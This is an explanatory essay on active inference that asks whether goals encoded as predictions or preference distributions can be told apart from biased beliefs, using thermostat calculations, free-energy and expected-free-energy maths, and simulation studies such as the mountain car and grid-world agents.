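# Goals written as predictions in active inference, and whether they can be told apart from biased beliefs

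## What does it mean to treat a goal as a prediction?

Active inference is a theory of how brains perceive and act, and engineers also use it to build artificial agents. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed it since about 2009. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, and perception, learning and action all reduce the mismatch between that model and what the agent observes. The theory tries to do without a separate reward quantity. It represents an agent's goals, like its beliefs, as probability distributions over what the agent will observe, and the agent acts to make its observations match. For example, an agent that wants to be warm in some sense predicts that it will be warm.

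Calling a goal a prediction may be a deep claim or an awkward choice of words, depending on what "prediction" means. A thermostat shows the difference in a simple case.

### One thermostat, two descriptions

Suppose a household thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its thermometer reads 17. The 20 is the setpoint, the value that the system acts to maintain. The gap of 3 degrees is the error signal, and the furnace runs while the gap persists. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* points out that the feedback loop has to stay active even after the error reaches zero, because people open doors and turn on ovens, which changes the room's temperature again.

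The same thermostat can also be described as "predicting" that the room is at 20 degrees. If the thermometer reads 17, the prediction is off by 3 degrees. Either changing the prediction to 17 or heating the room to 20 would remove the error. The thermostat can't turn its own dial, so it heats the room until the prediction comes true.

The same mechanism can be described in terms of predictions or set points. Slate Star Codex's *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (2019) maps the terms of predictive coding onto those of William Powers, who held that organisms act to keep their perceptions near reference values. "Prediction" becomes "set point", and "prediction error" becomes "deviation from set point". The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) expresses the same correspondence mathematically. Goals enter the equations as set points, which are formally prior beliefs, and the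 prediction error becomes the current observation minus the set point.

One complaint about the glossary is that it stretches the word "predict". A person who steps outside in Antarctica predicts, with total confidence, that they will be cold. If something in that person also "predicts" a comfortable temperature, it is not predicting in the usual sense, because people revise ordinary predictions when the evidence goes against them.

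There is another reason not to rely too much on the thermostat example. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) discusses the Watt governor, a device with spinning metal balls that kept steam engines at a steady speed. An observer can describe the governor as performing inference, but the commentary holds that the governor *is* a model of its environment from the observer's point of view and does not *have* one. The same applies to a thermostat, which stores one number and no probabilities, so we can describe how it works without saying that it predicts anything.

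Describing a goal as a prediction is no longer optional when an agent is built with a model inside it. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) simulated an agent that lives on a line with a heat source at one point. It can sense its temperature and move. It starts at 20 degrees, and the desired temperature is 4. They encoded this goal as false physics in the agent's model, where its temperature drifts to 4 on its own. The simulated world has no such drift, so the readings contradict the model, and the agent moves until it senses 4. Here "the agent believes it will end up at 4 degrees" is a fair reading of the equations.

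### The small amount of probability needed

A probability distribution gives each possibility a number, and the numbers add up to one. For example, a thermostat might control a room that is either warm or cold, using an imperfect sensor that reports either "fine" or "low". Its prior, the distribution it holds before checking the sensor, gives warm a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. The thermostat also stores the probability of each report in each kind of room. The sensor reports "low" 80% of the time in a cold room and 10% of the time in a warm one.

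Multiplying these together gives a probability for every combination of room and report: 0.09 for warm and low, 0.08 for cold and low, 0.81 for warm and fine, 0.02 for cold and fine. This table is a generative model, a joint distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they cause. Working agents use the same kind of model, but with much larger tables that also cover sequences of states and the effects of actions.

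Now the sensor reports "low". Under the model, that report had a total probability of 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. Dividing each part by the total gives the posterior, the distribution after the evidence, which is 0.53 for warm and 0.47 for cold. The surprise of the report is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln 0.17, or about 1.77. Buckley and colleagues prefer the word "surprisal", because the quantity measures how improbable a report is under a model, not how startled anyone feels.

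How surprising an event is therefore depends on whose distribution we use to measure it. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, gives the example of someone under a scalding shower. All the evidence supports the hypothesis that the shower is too hot, and any further test would confirm it. Yet for active inference to get them to the tap, their model has to treat being in that shower as extremely unlikely. Bruineberg compares the brain to a crooked scientist who tampers with the world to protect a favourite theory, "I am alive".

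The last piece of vocabulary is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) · ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

The sum runs over all the possibilities x. It is zero when Q and P agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Let Q be the thermostat's forecast for the next hour with the furnace off, 0.5 warm and 0.5 cold, and let P be 0.9 warm and 0.1 cold. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51. If turning the furnace on changes the forecast to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence drops to about 0.04, so a device that picks the smaller number turns the furnace on. (The order matters. With the furnace off, swapping Q and P gives 0.37.)

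Choosing actions this way is close to current practice. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes the goal-seeking part of a plan's score as the KL divergence between the agent's forecast and a preference distribution. Other parts of the score deal with uncertainty. An older version of the theory has no such comparison and relies on predictions too firm to revise, as the agent on the line does.

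This section has used 0.9 in two ways. In the sensor example, it was the thermostat's prior probability that the room was warm. In the KL calculation, it was how strongly somebody wanted the room to be warm. The arithmetic works equally well for both. But if the 0.9 in the sensor example had been a wish, the posterior would have been biased by that wish. Starting from even odds, the same "low" report gives a probability of only 0.11 that the room is warm.

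### Two senses of "belief"

The literature uses "belief" for both kinds of 0.9. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explicitly uses the word in the sense of Bayesian belief updating, as opposed to the beliefs of folk psychology. In this technical sense, a belief is any probability distribution the agent holds, whether or not anyone means it to match the facts. An everyday belief is a commitment about how things are, and a person who learns that it is false has a reason to drop it.

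"Goals are beliefs" may mean only that goals are probability distributions. Some proponents clearly intend more. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) quotes Friston and two co-authors as holding that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". That is a claim about minds, and it does not follow from the fact that goals and beliefs share a mathematical format.

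### Which side has to give way

Philosophers usually separate belief from desire by direction of fit, and the standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the basket contains margarine. As Thompson (1998) explains the example, the detective fixes the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper fixes it by changing what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's. Both lists can contain the same words, so the words alone don't show which list is which.

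*Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) describes a version of this pair, a listener and a speaker who both predict the sound of the word "head" and both hear something closer to "had". They make the same prediction but respond differently when it fails. The listener concludes that the word was "had", or adjusts what "head" should sound like, while the speaker moves their tongue to bring the sound closer to "head".

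The philosopher Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor into a test. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire tends to endure and dispose the person to bring it about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply with cases that don't seem to fit. Fred is sure it will not rain and stays sure under enormous black clouds. Sue wants the 49ers to win, but stops wanting it once they start losing. These cases seem to seriously weaken endurance as a mark of desire. They are less of a problem for the other half of Smith's test, the disposition to act, because Fred does nothing to keep the rain away.

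### Where the idea came from

The theory grew out of two earlier lines of work, which explain much of its vocabulary. The first is that of Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist who treated perception as inference from sensations to their causes. He thought action served perception, because each voluntary movement was an experiment that checked whether one had understood the scene. The second is cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and purposeful machines. *The predictive brain and its cybernetic origins* gives the central role to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who thought that organisms keep "essential variables" such as blood sugar within livable limits by feedback, much as a thermostat controls temperature. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant linked control to modelling by arguing that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

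*Cybernetics and the free-energy principle* contrasts action as hypothesis-testing with action as predictive control, and credits Friston's framework with combining the two. Slate Star Codex suggests that the confusing language may have arisen because researchers first used "prediction" and "surprise" for modelling the world, where the terms made sense, and kept them when they moved on to movement and motivation.

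*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) took the step from controlling variables to replacing reward. It specified good behaviour by a distribution over desired states, without using reward or value. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) generalised the idea. In control theory, an agent chooses actions that minimise cost, whereas the agent in this paper expects to follow the low-cost path, and its actions make that expectation true.

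### Looking for a goal from the outside

The setpoint criterion is a proposal for identifying what an unfamiliar system wants. It counts an internal state as a goal, like the setting on a thermostat's dial, if the system acts to shrink the gap between that state and what it senses. The criterion is related to the action-based theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held account and traces to Anscombe's remark that the primitive sign of wanting is "trying to get". The encyclopedia adds that a person can want a mango without currently trying to get one, so the theory has to define desire in terms of dispositions to act. The setpoint criterion must also include dispositions, because otherwise a thermostat would have no setpoint whenever the furnace broke down.

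The thermostat passes easily, but the 2009 experiment is a harder case. Friston and colleagues used a standard problem in which a car must park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. They built a training world whose forces carried the car to the parking spot on their own. With the agent's actions switched off, they pushed the car about for 16 trials, and the agent learned the forces roughly correctly. Then they moved it to the ordinary landscape and switched its actions on and its learning off. The agent still expected the forces to carry it to the parking spot. They no longer did, so it made up the difference by backing up the opposite slope, and it reached the spot.

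The learned expectation was the same in both worlds. It was an accurate belief about forces in the first but false in the second, where it worked as a goal because the experimenters had let the agent act and stopped it from learning. Someone who examined the finished agent without knowing how it was made would find a model with the wrong physics and a controller that cancels prediction errors. They could describe it as an agent with a goal, or as an agent with a mistaken view of hills that happens to push it uphill. The criterion picks out the stored expectation under either description. If a wanted state and an expected state have the same form, finding a stored value that the system acts to match may not show which of them it is.

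People who study trained neural networks are in the stranger's position, because nobody wrote the networks' goals in by hand. Whether a network has a goal or a mistaken belief also affects what to do next, since better evidence ought to correct a mistaken belief, while a system with a goal can use the same evidence to pursue it more effectively.

Telling a goal from a belief by inspecting a network's weights looks difficult. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights, which it failed to do. The networks only sorted points and took no actions, so the result does not test the setpoint criterion, but it is a reason not to expect goals to be easy to find in the weights. The part of an agent that scores actions can also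 hold knowledge of the world. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) shows that when an agent has trained on several goals, its value estimates, which rate actions by how well they serve each goal, can contain enough information to reconstruct an accurate model of the environment.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) offers criteria for beliefs. Roughly, a network uses a world model if its computation passes through a representation of the process that generated its data. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose motion depends on an internal floor plan showing where the robot is. The floor plan counts as a world model because it changes with the state of the room. A fixed target position would not count, but neither would a fixed error about where the robot is.

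## How can a prediction that refuses to be revised produce action?

The older version of active inference gives an agent one generative model and no separate store of goals. The model represents what the agent wants, such as a full stomach or a body temperature near 37 degrees, as a "stubborn prediction", an expectation so firm that contrary evidence barely changes it. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this version "optimistic" predictive processing and find two kinds of optimism in it. The agent expects to be in a good state, and it also expects surroundings that can meet its needs.

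A firm expectation produces action only if something turns the mismatch between expectation and observation into muscle activity. In active inference, variational free energy does this.

### One quantity, reduced in two ways

The thermostat in the previous section had a prior of 0.9 on "warm" and received the report "low", which had a surprise of 1.77. Calculating this surprise meant adding up the probability of the report over the room's two possible states, which is easy. An animal would have to add up over everything that might have caused its sensations, which isn't feasible. In the theory, it instead minimises a quantity that is easier to compute and never smaller than the surprise.

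The substitute involves a working guess Q about the hidden states:

F = surprise + KL(Q ‖ posterior)

A KL divergence is never negative, so F is an upper bound on surprise. Written this way, F seems to require the very things the agent can't compute. But it also has a second form, which Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, describe as complexity minus accuracy:

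F = KL(Q ‖ prior) − average under Q of ln P(observation | state)

This form needs only the guess, the prior and the stored probabilities of each report.

Before the thermostat reacts to the report, its guess is still 0.9 warm. The guess equals the prior, so complexity is zero, and F is −(0.9 · ln 0.1 + 0.1 · ln 0.8), about 2.09. Revising the guess to the correct posterior, 0.53 warm, lowers F to 1.77. This equals the surprise of the report, and further revision can't lower F below it. If the furnace then warms the room and the sensor reports "fine", the surprise of the new report is only −ln 0.83, about 0.19.

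So perception can close the gap between F and the surprise, but only action can change the surprise. As Bruineberg puts it, an animal that only perceives becomes more and more certain that it is too cold.

In Friston and colleagues' account, the agent's estimates and movements both follow the slope of F downhill. Action can affect F only through the senses, because moving changes what the agent observes but not its model.

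### A body at 35 degrees

How far an estimate shifts depends on precision, the inverse of variance. A thermometer whose readings have a variance of 1 has a precision of 1, and one with a variance of 0.25 has a precision of 4. When two sources conflict, the more precise one gets more weight.

For a single hidden variable with bell-curve uncertainty, Buckley and colleagues show that F comes down to two squared errors, each multiplied by a precision (plus terms that don't depend on the estimate). Let o be the sensed body temperature, m the agent's estimate and 37 the mean of its prior:

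F = ½ [ Po · (o − m)² + Pp · (m − 37)² ]

Po is the sensor's precision and Pp is the prior's. The estimate with the lowest F is the weighted average (Po · o + Pp · 37) / (Po + Pp). If the sensed temperature is 35, with Pp = 4 and Po = 1, the estimate is 36.6. With the precisions swapped, it is 35.4. In both cases, changing the estimate can't lower F below 1.6.

Now suppose the agent can shiver. The slope of F gives a push of Po · (m − o) on the sensed temperature, which is 1.6 at the start. As the body warms, o rises and m rises with it. If shivering is strong enough, both end at 37, where F is zero. Shivering pulls the reading towards the estimate rather than directly towards 37, while the prior holds the estimate above the reading until the two meet.

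If the agent can't shiver, o stays at 35. Assuming the sensor is right, the agent goes on estimating 36.6, which is false by 1.6 degrees. A few other settings show how the error and the push are related:

| Prior precision | Sensory precision | Estimate without action | Error in the estimate | Push to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 36.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 35.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 35.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
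| 4 | 0.1 | 36.95 | 1.95 | 0.2 |

The push always equals the sensory precision times the error in the estimate. An agent built like this acts only while its estimate of its own temperature is wrong, and for a given sensor, a stronger push requires a larger error. The prior is both a setpoint and a biased belief, and weakening it weakens both. Relatedly, Junker and colleagues think the relative precision of predictions and observations can determine direction of fit.

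A prior of 37 isn't always a bias, though. If it reflected the usual temperature of bodies in this situation, 36.6 would be the best available estimate from a noisy sensor. The prior becomes a bias when it is set to 37 because the animal needs to be at 37, and stays at that value however cold the water is. Buckley and colleagues say that expectations that perception can't satisfy in effect encode the organism's desires.

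The last row of the table is a problem for the theory. Ignoring the sensor protects the prediction but leaves almost nothing to drive action. An agent that moves by prediction seems to need to discount its senses and respond to them at the same time.

### Moving an arm by predicting it

In most accounts of movement, the brain sends commands to the muscles. *Action Prevents Error* (Vance, 2017) describes optimal feedback control as a dominant approach. In this approach, a controller works out the command, and an estimator uses a copy of it to forecast the resulting sensations. Active inference replaces these commands with the brain's predictions of what the body will feel, mostly through proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and what the muscles are doing.

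When someone reaches for a cup, the intention starts as a high-level prediction about the arm. Lower levels translate it into the signals that the muscles would send if the arm were already reaching. Motor neurons in the spinal cord compare these predicted signals with the real ones, and the difference makes the muscles contract until the two match. This contraction uses the reflex arc, a short loop from muscle to spinal cord and back.

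But before the arm moves, every signal from it is evidence that it isn't moving. The brain could accept this evidence and drop the prediction, and then the arm would never move. Vance calls this the action/revision problem, the question of what determines whether the brain moves the arm or revises the prediction. One suggested answer is that predictions for action are conditional, such as "if I raised my arm, I would feel this". Vance replies that raising the arm wouldn't make that conditional true, so the conditional can't supply the error that the reflex removes. The brain has to predict unconditionally that the arm is moving when it isn't.

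The standard answer is that, just before the movement, the brain turns down the precision, or weight, of signals that would revise the prediction. Researchers call this sensory attenuation. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, separates these ascending errors from the descending ones that drive the reflex, which keep their weight. This deals with the last row of the table, because the agent can discount its senses on one pathway and respond to them on the other. It also gives a reason why people don't copy the movements they watch, since the brain then turns down both kinds of error.

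Brown, Adams and colleagues simulated this in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (2013) by giving an agent a prior belief that it was briefly producing a force. An attenuation parameter controlled how far sensory precision fell as it did so. The agent produced the force when attenuation was set to 6, but at 2 it confidently inferred that nothing was happening and hardly acted. Brown and colleagues call this a failure of movement, although when they tested a range of settings, movement at 2 was about half its maximum.

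The same model accounts for a known illusion in the force-matching task, where people feel a force on one finger and then reproduce it, either by pressing on themselves or by operating a robot. When they press on themselves, they press too hard. In the simulation, this happens because attenuation makes the agent less certain how hard it is pressing. The explanation also has to assume that people report the lower edge of their 90% confidence range, because attenuation mostly widens the range rather than shifting its centre.

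People with schizophrenia match the real force more closely in this task. To imitate this, Brown and colleagues reduced the agent's attenuation and, so that it could still move, made its higher-level predictions more precise. Its matching improved, but when it pressed a finger on its hand, it also inferred a nonexistent force pushing the hand back against the finger. During a movement, the felt force always lags behind the predicted force, and an agent that treats both as precise has to explain the shortfall.

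An older explanation of the illusion is that the brain predicts the touch from a copy of the motor command, and that well-predicted touches feel weaker. Brown and colleagues object that people also become less sensitive to touches that an experimenter applies while they move, and even to touches up to 400 milliseconds before they start. A copy of the command couldn't have predicted those touches. This is decent evidence that the brain turns down bodily signals around the time of a movement, but weaker evidence that predictions drive the movement, because a brain that used commands could turn the signals down too. Vance keeps the idea that the mind minimises prediction error but drops the idea that predictions drive movement, and proposes that action prevents errors from arising.

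### Teaching a car to expect the hilltop

A prediction about an arm lasts a moment, but the 2009 mountain-car experiment shows how a model can acquire a lasting prediction. In the experiment, an agent learned to expect forces that the ordinary hills didn't supply.

To build the training world, Friston and colleagues started with the goal, a bell-curve distribution of positions and velocities centred on the parking place. They then adjusted the forces until a car with no driver would end up roughly in that distribution. The agent's model had no term for action and learned only how cars move in that world, not how to drive them.

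Even after the car reached its parking place on the ordinary hill, the agent kept applying a little force to stop it from sliding back. When the experimenters added a wind, the agent cancelled it and stayed on course. It didn't perceive the wind because it didn't expect any. Friston and colleagues write that action "tries to conceal" the discrepancy between the real equations and the ones in the agent's model.

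Friston and colleagues then gradually lowered the precision of the learned expectations. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum. With less precision it kept rocking at the bottom of the hill, and finally it stopped countering gravity. The researchers compare this to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease, and suggest that dopamine may encode precision. The comparison is speculative, but as in the table, less precise expectations produced less action in the simulation.

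Another agent in the same paper expected to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping chaotic path, in a world where things left alone settle to rest. Its expected motion had a standard deviation of about 0.00034, so sensory evidence had almost no chance of changing the expectation. The agent traced the path and resisted outside forces when action was on, but those forces pushed it around the resting point when action was off.

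The agent never received a reward, but the experimenters had shaped the training world around the states they wanted, and they accept that the learned parameters encode an implicit cost function. The experiment shows that a false expectation can produce skilled behaviour. It doesn't show that an agent could keep that expectation while learning about the real hills, because this agent had stopped learning before the test. One of the main objections to this version of the theory concerns whether an agent can keep such expectations and still learn new values. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes a later mountain-car simulation in which the agent gets a cost function directly.

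Bruineberg thinks the question of where optimistic expectations come from also arises for animals. An animal that learned only the statistics of its actual surroundings would come to expect cold and hunger wherever these were common. It has to learn instead from something closer to an ideal world, which parents and teachers partly arrange for humans. Bruineberg admits that the active inference literature has not developed this idea far.

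### Does acting require a false belief?

Wiese argues that if active inference is right about movement, action depends on systematic misrepresentation, mainly of precision. Just before a reach, the brain treats signals from the arm as unreliable, however reliable they are.

Wiese holds that the error in the precision estimates is part of how the mechanism works, because correcting it would do damage. Either the person couldn't start moving, or the brain would have to compensate with overconfident predictions and would then infer phantom forces like the one in the simulation. Other false representations are merely tolerable. A watch that loses ten seconds a day is good enough, but a more accurate one would work at least as well.

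Perhaps these precision estimates don't represent anything and only act as a switch for sensory signals. Wiese answers that attenuation is partial, since people in the force-matching task still feel the force. This reply seems inadequate, because a volume knob also has intermediate settings and doesn't misrepresent how loud the music is. A better argument for his view is that elsewhere in the theory, precision represents how reliable a signal is and is used to settle conflicts between the senses. If it has the same meaning here, it is reasonable to say that the estimate is wrong just before a movement.

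The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Wiese that the prediction of arm movement is also a misrepresentation. Wiese is less sure, because the movement then makes the prediction true. He compares it to a desire for hot tea, which it would be strange to call false because there is no tea yet. But the theory uses the same representation for perceiving a movement and for causing one, so that representation may not have a clear direction of fit, and Wiese leaves the question open. The comparison with desire doesn't help with the precision estimates, because the movement doesn't make them true.

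Junker and colleagues use Wiese's phrase more broadly, for expectations about the whole environment that are biased towards places where the agent would do well. Wiese didn't claim that much, but the broader use fits the mountain car, whose model is wrong about the hills.

Bruineberg compares the brain to a crooked scientist to argue against treating it as an honest tester of hypotheses. If an experiment gives the wrong answer, the animal tries others until one gives the right answer, and it never gives up the theory that it is the kind of creature that lives at 37 degrees. Bruineberg doesn't regard this as a defect, because he thinks the generative model describes an animal doing well in its surroundings, and the state it assigns the highest probability is the best one for the animal. If so, it is a mistake to criticize the prediction of 37 degrees as false, because it was never meant to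 report the animal's actual temperature.

That is a good defence of the prior of 37, which can be a standard and not a report, but it doesn't cover the estimate of 36.6. The agent has only that estimate to tell it how cold it is, for example when judging how much longer it can stay in the water. The person in Bruineberg's scalding shower likewise has to register that the water is too hot in order to turn the tap the right way. When one model both sets the goal and estimates the current state, the goal biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the precisions. Later versions of active inference score plans against a separate preference distribution, so the goal can be represented there instead.

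## How does expected free energy compare what is forecast with what is preferred?

The later version of active inference stores what the agent wants separately from what it expects. In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) had the agent forecast the result of each plan it could follow and give the plan a score, called its expected free energy, where lower is better. The score depends on how the forecast compares with a preference distribution, which puts high probability on the outcomes the agent wants, and on how much the agent would learn by following the plan.

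The goal is still a probability distribution, though, and that has an odd effect on what the agent chooses.

### From a plan to a score

Most of these agents work with a finite list of states and choose between plans, which are sequences of actions (called policies in the literature). Their knowledge and goals are stored in tables labelled with letters. A, the observation model, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The thermostat in the first section had one for its imperfect sensor. B, the transition model, gives the probability of each next state for every present state and action. C, the preference distribution, can cover either states or observations.

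To forecast the result of a plan, the agent starts from its estimate of the present state and applies B once for each action. If C is about observations, the agent also uses A to work out what it would observe in the forecast states. Then it scores the plan:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the KL divergence between the forecast and the preference distribution. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be, on average, about its next observation if it knew what state it was in. The thermostat's sensor makes fewer mistakes in a warm room, so ambiguity is 0.33 there and 0.50 in a cold room. This gives the thermostat a slight reason to heat the room even if it has no preferred temperature. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* gives the more natural example of switching on a light in the dark.

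Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about A and B. The formula subtracts novelty, so plans the agent has rarely tried score better.

The agent converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. Writing G for expected free energy:

P(plan) = exp(−G(plan)) / Σ exp(−G)

The sum runs over all the plans. Many versions first multiply G by a precision, and a high precision puts nearly all the probability on the best plan. In the theory, these probabilities represent the agent's beliefs about what it will do. This keeps part of the original idea, because the agent predicts that it will follow a good plan and then does so.

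In the standard scheme, for each action it could take now, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that start with that action. It then takes the action with the largest total, which may not be the first step of the most probable plan.

### Why an 80% chance can beat a certainty

Suppose the thermostat now has a perfect sensor and no uncertainty about B, so ambiguity and novelty are zero and only risk is left. The room is cold. The thermostat can leave the furnace off, in which case the room warms only if the sun comes out. It can also run the furnace alone, or run the furnace and an electric heater that guarantees a warm room. Fuel and electricity are free.

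| Plan | Forecast (warm, cold) | Risk if C is (0.9, 0.1) | Expected log preference if C is (0.9, 0.1) | Risk if C is (0.999, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace off | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.511 | −1.204 | 2.761 |
| Furnace | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.044 | −0.545 | 0.882 |
| Furnace and heater | (1, 0) | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0.001 |

With a preference of (0.9, 0.1), the furnace alone has the lowest risk. The thermostat ranks an 80% chance of a warm room above a certainty of one, even though its preference favours warm over cold by nine to one. Risk measures the mismatch between the forecast and preferred distributions, and (0.8, 0.2) is closer to (0.9, 0.1) than (1, 0) is. A plan with exactly a 90% chance of a warm room would have zero risk.

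The expected log preference is the average of ln C, weighted by the forecast. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, show that expected free energy reduces to this quantity when the terms for uncertainty drop out, and they identify it with expected utility in economics. It ranks certainty first. The two rankings differ by one term, as Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show for a world that the agent can observe fully:

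risk = −(expected log preference) − entropy of the forecast

Entropy is the average surprise of the outcomes, calculated from the forecast's own probabilities. It is 0.50 for the furnace alone and zero for the furnace with the heater. Leaving the heater off lowers expected log preference by 0.44 but raises entropy by 0.50, so the furnace alone scores better.

A theory about minimising surprise can reward unpredictable outcomes because expected free energy uses two distributions, the forecast and the preferences, C. The agent avoids outcomes that would be surprising under C, but when several outcomes are equally preferred, it favours a forecast that spreads widely across them.

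The entropy term can also be read as curiosity. In a fully observed world, the entropy of the forecast equals the information the agent expects to gain by looking at the outcome. Such a term is useful when there is something to find out. Sajid and colleagues simulated agents in a T-shaped maze and found that those maximising expected utility did not use informative cues, while those minimising expected free energy sought information and pursued their goals.

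But the thermostat has nothing useful to find out. It is uncertain about the next hour only because it chose the less reliable plan. Friston and colleagues write that an agent seeks information until there is none left to gain, and then pursues its preferences. The thermostat never gets to pursue its preferences, because every hour with the furnace alone creates new uncertainty.

### What a preference of 0.9 means

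Somebody who gives warmth a preference of 0.9 might mean that the room should be warm 90% of the time. If so, the thermostat is right to reject an option that guarantees warmth. Or they might want the room to be warm all the time, and use the remaining 0.1 to show that the preference is mild. Both meanings are written as the same probability distribution, and risk is always lowest when the forecast matches that distribution, which fits only the first meaning.

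Rewards don't have this problem. A reward of 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one makes warm better than cold without implying that some rooms should be cold. Probabilities also have to add up to one, so the preference for one outcome can't be considered separately from the preferences for the others, as Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*.

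Da Costa and colleagues convert rewards into preferences by making C proportional to exp(β · reward), where β represents how motivated the agent is. With the rewards above, a β of about 2.2 gives (0.9, 0.1) and a β of about 6.9 gives (0.999, 0.001). The last column of the table shows that the thermostat with the higher β ranks certainty first. For these three plans, the ranking changes once the preference for warmth passes about 0.924. As β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties.

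So a weakly motivated agent of this kind counts a certain amount of failure as ideal, as well as trying less hard.

Sharpening the preference is different from raising the precision in the softmax. With C at (0.9, 0.1) and a precision of 1, the thermostat gives its three plans probabilities of 24%, 39% and 37%, in the order of the table. At a precision of 16, the furnace alone gets 73% and the guaranteed plan 27%, so raising the precision makes the thermostat less likely to choose the guaranteed plan.

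Even with a perfectly sharp preference, an agent is guaranteed to make the reward-maximising choice only when it looks one step ahead. With longer plans, the standard scheme credits an action for every plan that starts with it, including plans whose later steps the agent would reject when the time came. Da Costa and colleagues prove that a recursive version called sophisticated inference solves this, because it assumes that the agent's later actions will also minimise expected free energy.

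Some evidence suggests that people like a spread of outcomes. Schwartenbeck and colleagues asked 20 people who hadn't eaten for at least three and a half hours to choose between pairs of snack lotteries. Each lottery gave an equal chance of winning any one of its one to four different snacks, so more snacks meant more entropy. People's choices depended on both how much they liked the snacks and how many there were. In trials where matching predicted a clear choice and expected utility did not, 75% of choices agreed with matching. But three of the 20 significantly avoided entropy.

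This is weak evidence that people would turn down a guarantee. The experimenters had left out the snacks that each person strongly liked or disliked, so choosing variety meant getting different acceptable snacks, not taking a 20% chance of a bad outcome. The matching model's advantage can also be small. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports that the model explained 81% of the variance in behaviour in an experiment with 24 people, against 78% for expected utility.

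### Changing the goal leaves each forecast alone

Suppose the owner of the room starts storing wine there and reverses the preference to (0.1, 0.9). The risks of the three plans become 0.511, 1.363 and 2.303, and the thermostat leaves the furnace off. Its forecasts haven't changed, and it still gives the room an 80% chance of being warm if the furnace runs. In Da Costa and colleagues' equations, the forecast for a plan is the product of the transition probabilities along the way, and the agent uses C only to score that forecast.

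In the older version, a new goal changes what the agent thinks is happening now. In the previous section's example of the cold body, lowering the prior from 37 degrees to 30 would have reduced the estimated temperature from 36.6 to 31, even with the same thermometer reading.

The preference does affect the thermostat's forecast of the room when no plan is specified, because the thermostat then averages over its plans, weighting each by its softmax probability. At a precision of 1, this gives an 80% chance of a warm room under the original preference and 63% under the reversed one. The difference isn't wishful thinking, because the thermostat is predicting its own behaviour, which is justified if it really chooses plans with those probabilities.

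*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes preferences as an "optimism bias" in the agent's model, which makes preferred sensations count as more likely. That description is misleading if it suggests that the forecast for each plan is optimistic. (Whether C belongs to the generative model at all is a separate dispute.)

The same arrangement works with neural networks in place of tables. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treated reward as an additional observation that the agent prefers to receive. At each step, the agent samples 1,000 plans of 12 steps and scores the forecast for each. It keeps the best 100, samples new plans around them, and repeats this for 10 rounds. The agent applies its preference when it scores the forecasts, after the network has made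 them.

### Four kinds of preference in a small grid

An agent that has to learn B learns it by acting, and its preferences influence which actions it tries. Torresan and colleagues studied this in a 3-by-3 grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It could see which square it was in but had to learn what its four actions did. It considered all 256 possible plans of four moves, of which only six reach the goal (two moves right and two down, in any order).

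The researchers compared four kinds of preference distribution. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several, with more on the squares closer to the target. Each came in two forms, one with a different intermediate target for each step and one with the same final-goal distribution at every step. The researchers trained 10 agents with each kind of distribution for 200 episodes.

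With hard goals and intermediate targets, all 10 agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals and intermediate targets, they took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally. The agents without intermediate targets did worse. Their success rate fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes.

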